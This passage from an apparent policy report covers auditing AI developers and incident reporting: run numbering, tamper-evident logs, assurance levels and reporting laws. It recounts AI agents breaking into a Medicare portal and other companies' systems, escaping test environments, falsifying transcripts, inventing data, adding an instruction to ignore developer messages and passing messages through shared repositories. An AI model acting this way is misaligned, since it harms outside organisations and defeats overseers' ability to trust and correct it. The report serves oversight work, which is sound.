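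The calculation fails if someone removes the bad transcripts first. If the developer deletes all 1,000, the reviewer has no chance of finding one, however many she reads. If it deletes 900, her chance with 300 draws is about 26 per cent. After reading 300 clean transcripts, she might report with 95 per cent confidence that the problem affects fewer than 1 per cent of runs. That would be true of the files she was given, but the model's actual rate could be higher.

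A reviewer can detect deleted transcripts by sampling from a count of runs instead of from the files. Suppose the developer's system numbers each run as it starts, and there have been 100,000 runs. The reviewer picks 300 of those numbers at random and asks for the matching transcripts. If the developer has deleted 1,000 transcripts, she has a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one of them. As long as she treats an unexplained gap as seriously as a bad transcript, the developer gains nothing by deleting one.

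### Keeping the records intact

Gaps are informative only if they are rare. If routine deletion has already removed 30 per cent of the transcripts, the reviewer will find about 90 gaps in her sample of 300. Deliberately deleting another 1 per cent would add about three, which she would not notice. Developers therefore need fixed retention rules, such as keeping every transcript from a safety test until the review is over and for a set period afterwards. The reviewer can then ask about any gap that the rules don't explain. Developers may have to delete customers' conversations sooner for privacy reasons, but they can keep the run number, the date and the reason for the deletion.

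The numbers also need protection, because a developer could delete 1,000 transcripts and renumber the rest from 1 to 99,000. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by giving each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes or removes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. Anyone able to rewrite the log could recalculate all the codes, so the developer should send the latest one every day to the reviewer, who can later check the log against the codes she holds. Sending the codes doesn't reveal what the transcripts contain.

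Such a log still can't correct an entry that was false from the start. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified results in their own transcripts, and a log would store such results unchanged. It would also miss a run on a machine that wasn't connected to it.

Reviewers might catch unlogged runs through compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues describe as tracking how a company uses its computing power to check for undisclosed activity. If each setting of the hacking test used 200 hours of chip time, the four reported settings would account for 800 hours, and a record showing 1,000 would leave 200 unexplained. But compute accounting is technically difficult, and 200 hours would be easy to miss among the enormous amounts of computing that training uses. Brundage and colleagues hope auditors could use it to conclude, among other things, that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size.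 The method is therefore probably better at finding a hidden model than a hidden test.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good records won't help if the reviewer would rather not find problems. The best evidence on how to change that comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required annual environmental audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. The plants choose and pay the auditors, who visit three times a year and report to the state regulator. On average, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably didn't take all their readings.

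Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their study covered 473 plants, about half of them chosen at random for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant.
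- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, unannounced second visits that repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the study, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported only 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, suspiciously close to it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

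The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms signing up.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the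 top 1 per cent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think that the extreme readings were real.

The study tested the four rules as a package, so it can't be used to work out how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

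The reform did much less to make reporting complete. Each year around 30 per cent of the plants submitted no audit, and the new rules made no clear difference to that share. Some of these plants had closed or claimed to be exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit. At the start of the study the regulator had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit.

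### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Governments could charge every large developer a fee and pay the auditors from it, so that no auditor's income depended on pleasing the company under review. The fees would be easier to collect if there were few developers.

Random assignment would be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few organisations can thoroughly review a frontier AI developer. If three could do a particular job and one had a conflict of interest, the draw would be between two. An auditor would also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. Even without a lottery, a regulator could choose the auditor and stop the developer from replacing her because it disliked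 her report. This protection may matter more in AI than in Gujarat. An auditor who offends one of 473 plants can find other clients, but if there are only five developers, she may lose a fifth of her market by offending one.

Duflo and colleagues note that auditors' reputations matter more when there are only a few auditors, so a small market could encourage careful work. But they add that recent US history suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

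Back-checks would transfer best to AI. A second team, perhaps staffed by a government institute that doesn't do the original audits, could rerun a random 20 per cent of a developer's safety tests. The team can test exactly the same model because a saved checkpoint doesn't change, whereas a plant's emissions can change between visits. It would need the original settings, and it would have to run each test several times because a model's answers vary.

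The back-checkers in Gujarat knew what to measure and where because the regulator had fixed the list of pollutants. But a second team that reran only the four hacking settings in the developer's report would confirm all four scores and miss the fifth, which the report left out. The team should therefore choose its tests from the register or the log of runs rather than from the report.

Paying auditors for accuracy would work well for scores that a second team can reproduce. It would work less well for judgements, such as whether a risk is acceptable, because there is no measurement to compare them with. It might also encourage auditors to stick to standard tests when an unusual one would reveal more.

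### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in how long the audit takes, what the auditor can see and how much they have to trust the company.

| Level | Time and access | Omissions it could reveal | What could stay hidden | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests find | Undisclosed models and anything the company deliberately conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
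| AAL-2 | Months; samples of logs, internal records and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; any system, decision or relevant employee, plus compute accounting | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
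| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Selective disclosure and fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In the hacking example, an AAL-1 auditor might get a score of 44 per cent in her own tests if she gave the model enough tools and time, but she wouldn't learn that the developer already knew about it. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests. If she picked two of the five settings at random from a complete list, she would have a 40 per cent chance of including the fifth, but she would have no chance if the developer had left it off the list. At AAL-3 she could read internal messages about safety and would have a good chance of finding staff discussing the high score. At AAL-4 she could find the run in a protected log even if no one had mentioned it.

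Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these levels can catch careless omissions, but they aren't designed to catch a company determined to hide something. The higher levels weren't yet feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues tentatively estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and others soon invested heavily in the methods. METR's arrangement with Anthropic resembles AAL-3 in its length and contact with staff, but AAL-3 would give auditors full information about all the company's activities, including the model architecture, which Anthropic withholds.

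The proposal calls for safeguards against selective disclosure, including random sampling of logs, only at the highest levels. This seems too cautious, because some of these safeguards are simple enough to use at much lower levels. A developer doesn't need new hardware to number its runs, keep a list of its tests or let an AAL-1 auditor choose which transcripts to read.

Auditors also need a rule for information they request but don't receive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as in other kinds of audit. If the runs are numbered, an auditor can do this quite precisely. Suppose a test has 100 runs and the developer supplies 95 transcripts, which contain 38 successes. The true score is between 38 and 43 per cent, depending on the five missing runs. If the limit is 40 per cent, the auditor should report that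 the developer has not shown the model passed.

### Internal audit as keeper of the lists

Outside reviewers often arrive after the developer has run its tests and deleted some of the records. An internal audit team is there from the start, so it could keep the test register. It could also check several times a year that the retention rules work and that every gap in the run numbers has an explanation, and it could repeat a few tests chosen at random.

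Checking a company's logging and access controls would be cheaper than examining its models. Gomez and colleagues point out that these controls change more slowly than models, so the findings stay useful for longer. Ordinary IT and security auditors can also do much of the work, while testing a model for dangerous abilities requires scarce specialists. An annual check would be too infrequent, though, because major model releases come roughly every 110 days. A company could release three models before anyone noticed that the log had stopped recording properly.

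Internal audit's weakness is its limited independence. The auditors may own shares in the company, and the board that receives their findings doesn't have to show them to anyone else. Gomez and colleagues think that a company can keep some independence and outside credibility by combining its own chief audit executive with external specialists. The outside reviewer should also receive the internal auditors' reports in full and check a sample of their work, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so that she can use their lists without taking them on trust.

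### The cost and danger of deep access

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the lower ones may be too low. The computing alone in the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, which is within their range for an entire AAL-1 audit. Developers also have to spend staff time finding records and answering questions.

The security risk is probably a more serious objection. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and every additional person with access gives them another target. A stolen model could run without the developer's safeguards, so an audit that led to a theft might do more harm than the omission it was meant to find.

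Developers can reduce this risk by having auditors work on site or on monitored company devices. They can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Companies planning a merger already use "clean rooms", isolated environments in which a few people can study confidential information. Brundage and colleagues also describe how Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried software from OpenMined that runs evaluations in a secure part of a chip. The software protects both the model and the evaluator's test, since a developer that could see the questions might train its model to answer them. So far they have used it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

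Checking for completeness requires less sensitive access than most other parts of an audit. A reviewer can learn that a developer has 100,000 run numbers but only 99,000 transcripts without reading any of the transcripts. She needs to open only those she selects to check, and she can do that on the developer's premises. A developer worried about leaks has good reason to limit which transcripts leave the building, but much less reason to withhold their number.

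## When incidents must be reported, and to whom

Auditors examine a developer's records on a schedule, but incidents can happen at any time, such as when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers. Governments therefore also rely on incident reporting, which requires developers to tell officials about certain events by a deadline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this duty from information sharing, an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments that isn't triggered by a particular event. A reporting law must define which events count, and developers can usually withhold information about others.

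### Incidents, near misses and thresholds

An incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or does something nobody authorised. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or because somebody stepped in. The reporting threshold separates incidents a developer must report from those it may keep to itself.

Legislators often base the reporting threshold on harm, since deaths and financial losses are easier to recognise than dangerous behaviour. But harm depends partly on luck. Suppose an agent breaks into 100 servers in random order, and only one holds records that would hurt people if leaked. A harm-based rule requires no report until the agent reaches that server, on average after about 50 other break-ins. A rule based on behaviour, such as entering an outsider's system without permission, requires a report after the first break-in.

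The harm an incident causes is still a good way to judge who needs help and how quickly, but it is much less useful for predicting what the model might do next.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what happened next. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds when Services Australia contacted OpenAI and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency.

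| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check |
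| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

Many reports give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States when the agent got in. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

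OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the incident. For up to 54 of those days it apparently didn't know, and it found out only by searching billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Better monitoring would have shortened that period, but a reporting deadline wouldn't, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before telling the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said it had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

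The government's nine-day delay was a separate failure, although OpenAI contributed to it by writing to a public inbox about a "security vulnerability". Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day, and a weekend passed before they began testing the claim. They had confirmed the flaw by 15 September, but the news took four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Nobody asked OpenAI for details until a week after the confirmation, though its email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond. If a law had required OpenAI to report the flaw in mid-August, its email would have arrived about four weeks earlier but might have waited just as long for an answer.

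Sam Altman also had a chance to raise the matter in person. Bot Mutiny reports that he met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September and didn't mention it.

OpenAI deserves some credit for writing at all, because Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in by itself. He also said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". This was easy to promise because Anthropic had found no break-ins at Australian government websites. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI among the developers that reported other incidents months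 after they happened.

### Google's Gemini intrusions

Google notified the three companies its Gemini model had hacked, but it didn't tell the public until a newspaper asked. In May 2026 Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for several developers, was measuring Gemini's ability to hack a fictional company. The fictional company happened to have the same name as a real one, and the supposedly isolated test environment had a working internet connection. In one run, Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In two others, it found login details for different companies in public repositories and used them, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

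Irregular informed Google in late July, after the news about Hugging Face. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed the intrusions only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. By then Google had informed the three companies and federal authorities. The press accounts don't date those notices, so it is hard to tell whether Google was quicker to give notice than OpenAI.

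Google said it didn't go public because the intrusions had caused no damage and weren't misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended), since Gemini stopped once it had identified the systems as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security flaws and report them to the owner. The comparison is weak, because a company that offers a bounty has invited people to look. The claim that Gemini stopped is more important. If it is true, Gemini behaved better than OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But the claim comes from Google, so a reviewer would want the transcripts to check how many steps the model took after the first sign that the company was real.

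The case also shows a weakness in deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident. The intrusions happened in May, but Google's time to report would have begun only in late July. Legislators could close this gap by treating anything a contractor knows as known to the developer. Otherwise a developer might be slow to ask its contractors what happened.

### OpenAI's criteria for misalignment

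In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI then promised criteria for unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a security breach, and published them on 16 September.

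Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case of misalignment. The company's safety and alignment teams assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can take the case to senior leadership. A case that is ready for disclosure should be published within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). Complex cases take longer, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports no fixed timetable for them.

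The slow track is particularly for cases involving third parties. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and the Medicare break-in presumably would have too. The framework therefore sets deadlines mostly for behaviour that affected nobody outside OpenAI, and none for the cases outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI has good reason to delay telling the public about a flaw, since publishing it before its owner has fixed it would help other attackers, but this doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner.

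OpenAI published six reports with the framework:

- An unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, including one to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys and used one without permission. When it still couldn't find the earnings figures it wanted, it made them up.
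- A model that needed to cite a web page for its answer about lakes uploaded the answer to the internet and cited that.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through an internal software repository.
- Agents working together put a file on a public website so that they could share it, despite instructions to use only local files.

None of these incidents seems to have hurt anyone, so a rule that required reports only of harm would probably miss them all. Some were still useful warnings. Agents had also used a software repository as a message board before they attacked Hugging Face.

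The Medicare break-in was not among the six reports, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI may have been right to leave it out, because the agency had only just confirmed the flaw. OpenAI said that the reports weren't comprehensive and didn't show the full range or severity of the cases its framework covered. A warning like that makes an incomplete account much less misleading, but few readers would have guessed from it that an agent had broken into a government health portal.

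Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping test environments, setting up message boards and trying to get around monitoring. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts. Some of the incidents happened in tests where the companies were trying to make the models misbehave, and most are not known to have caused real harm.

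A total this large is less surprising than it sounds, because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests. A developer that runs 500,000 tests and finds misbehaviour in 2 per cent of them has 10,000 incidents. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one experiment, where the model couldn't complete the task any other way. Regulators therefore can't learn much from a total without knowing how many runs it came from and what the tests were designed to provoke.

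### What the rules require

The table sets out the main legal rules and OpenAI's voluntary one. The last column shows when OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in if it had counted as a reportable incident, assuming the company discovered it on 12 August. The actual email arrived on 10 September.

| Rule | What counts | Time allowed | Recipient | Medicare deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
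| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | State Department of Financial Services | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for a breach, 15 for the other harms | EU AI Office and national authorities | 17 August, as a breach |
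| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, with no limit for complex cases | The public | None |

Neither incident seems to have been reportable under SB 53. Goyal and colleagues state that the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting, because the act defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Medicare agent read some program files and left a test file behind, which is far below the act's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

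One part of the definition covers behaviour that has hurt nobody. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to draw out that deception. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified their own transcripts. They were taking a test of hacking rather than honesty, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption didn't cover them. The lawyer would still have to show that the deception met the risk threshold, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

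An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53's deadline as 15 days from the incident, but the act counts from discovery. In the Medicare case, the deadline would be 4 July if counted from the incident and 27 August if counted from discovery. The earlier deadline would have required OpenAI to report the break-in more than a month before it seems to have known about it. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it gives developers that monitor their models badly more time to report.

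Under the act, a developer doesn't have to finish investigating an incident before reporting it. According to the act's text, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report when it learns more. This largely answers OpenAI's reason for waiting in the Medicare case.

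California exempts these reports from its public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report with anonymised totals. If nothing in 2026 met the definition, the first annual report could show no incidents, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal that year. Members of the public can use the same reporting system, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself, but the office doesn't have to review reports from the public.

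New York's lawmakers first passed a broader rule in June 2025. Under that version, an incident could be reportable if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack might well have counted. Amendments then brought the act's definitions close to California's, so its main advantage over California's law is faster reporting. Neither incident is likely to count under the final version.

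The European rules are more likely to cover the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines for each kind. The attack, by hundreds of agents on another company, looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. It is more doubtful that the rules cover the Medicare break-in, since it did little damage, and it isn't clear how far they apply to a model that has never been on the European market. The authorities must protect the confidential information they receive. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains, the reports don't go to the public, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one about either case.

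The Next Web also points out that OpenAI signed this code before saying there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI is partly right, because the code's deadlines apply to breaches and harms, and a model rewriting its own instructions without hurting anyone may not count as either.

These laws are designed to inform officials, not to warn the owner of a system entered by a model, so even a perfect report would have gone to officials in California, New York or the EU and not to the Australian government. Data-breach laws often require a warning, but usually only when personal information is involved, and OpenAI said it had found no sign of that. A duty to notify the owner would have helped Services Australia more than a shorter deadline for reporting to California.

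The developer is also the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two that belong to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that it considered none of this a breach. OpenAI may be right, but a regulator can't check such a decision if it never hears about the event. This is a reason to require developers to keep a list of the events they decided not to report.

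### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A company that reports an incident may give the regulator evidence for a fine. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows how the law can still make reporting worthwhile. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it. A company that stays silent will pay 20 on average. It will report only if reporting costs no more than that, so the fine for a company that comes forward should be 20, or slightly less, instead of 100.

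A smaller fine for companies that report themselves hardly weakens the reason to obey the law, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay about 20 whether or not it later reports. The regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that have already confessed. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they swap a one in five chance of a large fine for a small certain one.

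The size of the fine needed depends heavily on the chance of discovery. If Services Australia had only a 2 per cent chance of noticing the break-in, a fine of 100 for silence would encourage reporting only if the charge for reporting were no more than 2. Keeping the charge at 20 would require a fine of 1,000. Numbering runs and protecting whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery, so the law could rely less on very large fines.

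A fine is often the smaller part of what a report costs. Suppose that the fine for an unreported incident is 100, and that bad publicity and lawsuits cost the developer another 25 whenever an incident becomes public. If the chance of being found out is 20 per cent, staying silent costs 25 on average. Reporting publicly also costs 25 before any fine, so it would only break even if the fine for a reported incident were zero. This is a good argument for keeping the first report confidential, as California does, because that avoids at least some of the costs of publicity and lawsuits.

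The model also assumes that a company knows what it has done, but OpenAI had to search its records to find out. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. If finding an incident costs 10 and reporting it costs 20, a developer that looks and reports pays 30, while one that never looks expects to pay only 20. The law could remove this advantage by cutting the charge for reporting to 10 or raising the fine for unreported incidents to 150. It could also require developers to search their records, which would be easier to enforce than fines set at exactly the right level.

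The discount should go only to companies that report an incident before someone else is about to expose it. Once a journalist has the story, discovery is almost certain, and the regulator learns little from a confession. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties disclosed them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of free software. Google would have had a better claim to a discount for the Gemini intrusions if it told the federal authorities before the newspaper called.

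### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA confidential accounts of things that went wrong. NASA removes the details that would identify them and circulates the lessons. A person who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the regulator learns of it in some other way, as long as the violation wasn't deliberate and didn't involve a crime or an accident. Airlines and other operators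 still have a fairly narrow duty to report accidents and some serious incidents to federal investigators.

This goes further than Kaplow and Shavell's reduced penalty, since a person who reports an honest mistake may face no penalty at all. The leniency makes sense because other people would rarely discover these mistakes and the next crew benefits from hearing about them.

AI has parts of an incident reporting system but lacks the most important one, an independent body to receive the reports. OpenAI lets any employee flag a case, but the company decides whether to report it externally, whereas a pilot can report an incident without the airline's permission. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The six companies involved at first were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and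 OpenAI. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements in safety, and it was looking at sharing with governments, but so far the companies mostly inform each other. The United States has also lost an obvious candidate to study the most serious cases, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats. The Trump administration cut the board in January 2025, according to Mother Jones.

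NASA's system would be harder to copy than it looks. An anonymous report about one flight can stay anonymous because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board would immediately identify the company because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The recipient would have to keep some reports secret and publish only the general lesson. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. OpenAI gave a similar caution about its six examples.

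### Narrow or broad triggers

The Frontier Model Forum prefers narrow triggers for mandatory reports and would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also argues that companies might share less with each other if sharing could trigger a legal duty. It adds that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the company had already found the cause.

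The argument about volume is serious. If developers had to report 30,000 incidents individually and each report took an hour to read, a regulator would need about 17 full-time staff for a year to read them. But a reporting rule can cover more than the incidents that cause harm without covering every incident. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents that involved misaligned agents. Its review was still under way, so the number could grow, but even a small office could read a few hundred short reports.

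The Forum is also right that definitions should be precise, but they can be precise without depending on harm. "The model entered another organisation's system without permission" is at least as clear as "the incident materially increased catastrophic risk". The first definition would have covered Medicare, Hugging Face and all three Gemini intrusions, and it would apply whether or not an intrusion caused damage. Its main weakness is that developers would argue about what permission means on a public website, as OpenAI's account of the US government sites suggests.

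Voluntary disclosure of near misses has a poor record so far. The public learned about the wiki, RubyGems and Gemini cases from people other than the developers. The companies may have told each other more, and a heavy-handed law might stop that. Legislators could specify that these exchanges don't themselves trigger a report, while still requiring companies to report the underlying event. Without that requirement, a developer could keep an incident from the regulator by telling its competitors first.

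Splitting each report into two would deal with the Forum's worry about deadlines. The developer would tell the regulator and the affected organisation what it knew within 72 hours of discovering the incident, and mark anything unconfirmed. A fuller account could follow in a month or two, when the company had worked out the cause. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the October inquiry it would welcome. The country could adopt the two-part report in the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027. It would also need a single address for these reports that someone checks every day, including weekends.

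There are too many near misses that stay inside the company to report one by one. A developer could instead send the regulator a quarterly count of each type, such as attempts to escape a test environment or disable monitoring. It would also report the number of runs and whether the tests were designed to provoke the behaviour. It would report an individual case only if the case was new or the model had hidden what it was doing. The developer would still decide what to count as an attempt, so an auditor should occasionally draw runs at random from the log and count the attempts herself.

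## Who answers for an incomplete account

When a developer's report is found to have omitted something material, people who ask who is accountable may mean different things. Someone is answerable if they have to explain what happened, at fault if they did something wrong, and liable if the law can punish them or make them pay. A new chief executive may have to explain an omission from before she joined, and a company may have to pay for one that none of its employees intended.

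### From the engineer to the regulator

Suppose the developer in the hacking example tells an outside evaluator about only four of its five settings. The evaluator reports that the model is below the 40 per cent limit, and a regulator accepts her report.

| Who | What they should explain | When they are at fault | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who left out the 44 per cent score | What she did with the result | She knew the report would mislead and had a safe way to say so | Rare without fraud |
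| Manager who approved the report | What he checked before approving it | He knew the score, or didn't ask the people who ran the test | Rare without fraud |
| Board | How bad results are supposed to reach it | It had no way of hearing about them, or ignored a warning | Shareholders can sue, but such cases are hard to win |
| Evaluator | What she asked for and didn't get | A competent evaluator would have asked for a list of settings | Depends on her contract and on who relied on her |
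| Regulator | Why it accepted the report | It could have demanded the list and didn't try | Very rare |

Fault depends mostly on what each person knew and could have done. An engineer who told her manager about the score, then saw it left out of the report, has done much of what could be expected of her, especially if whistleblower law wouldn't protect her for telling the evaluator. A manager who changed "44 per cent" to "one elevated result" is more at fault, because he knew the number and his readers wouldn't learn it.

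Most of the people who should have to explain an omission should not be punished for it. An evaluator, for example, may have done nothing wrong, but only she can say whether she asked the developer for a list and was refused, or never asked.

### What Boeing didn't tell the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that, after a regulator receives an incomplete account, explaining what happened, finding fault and assigning liability can lead to very different answers. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

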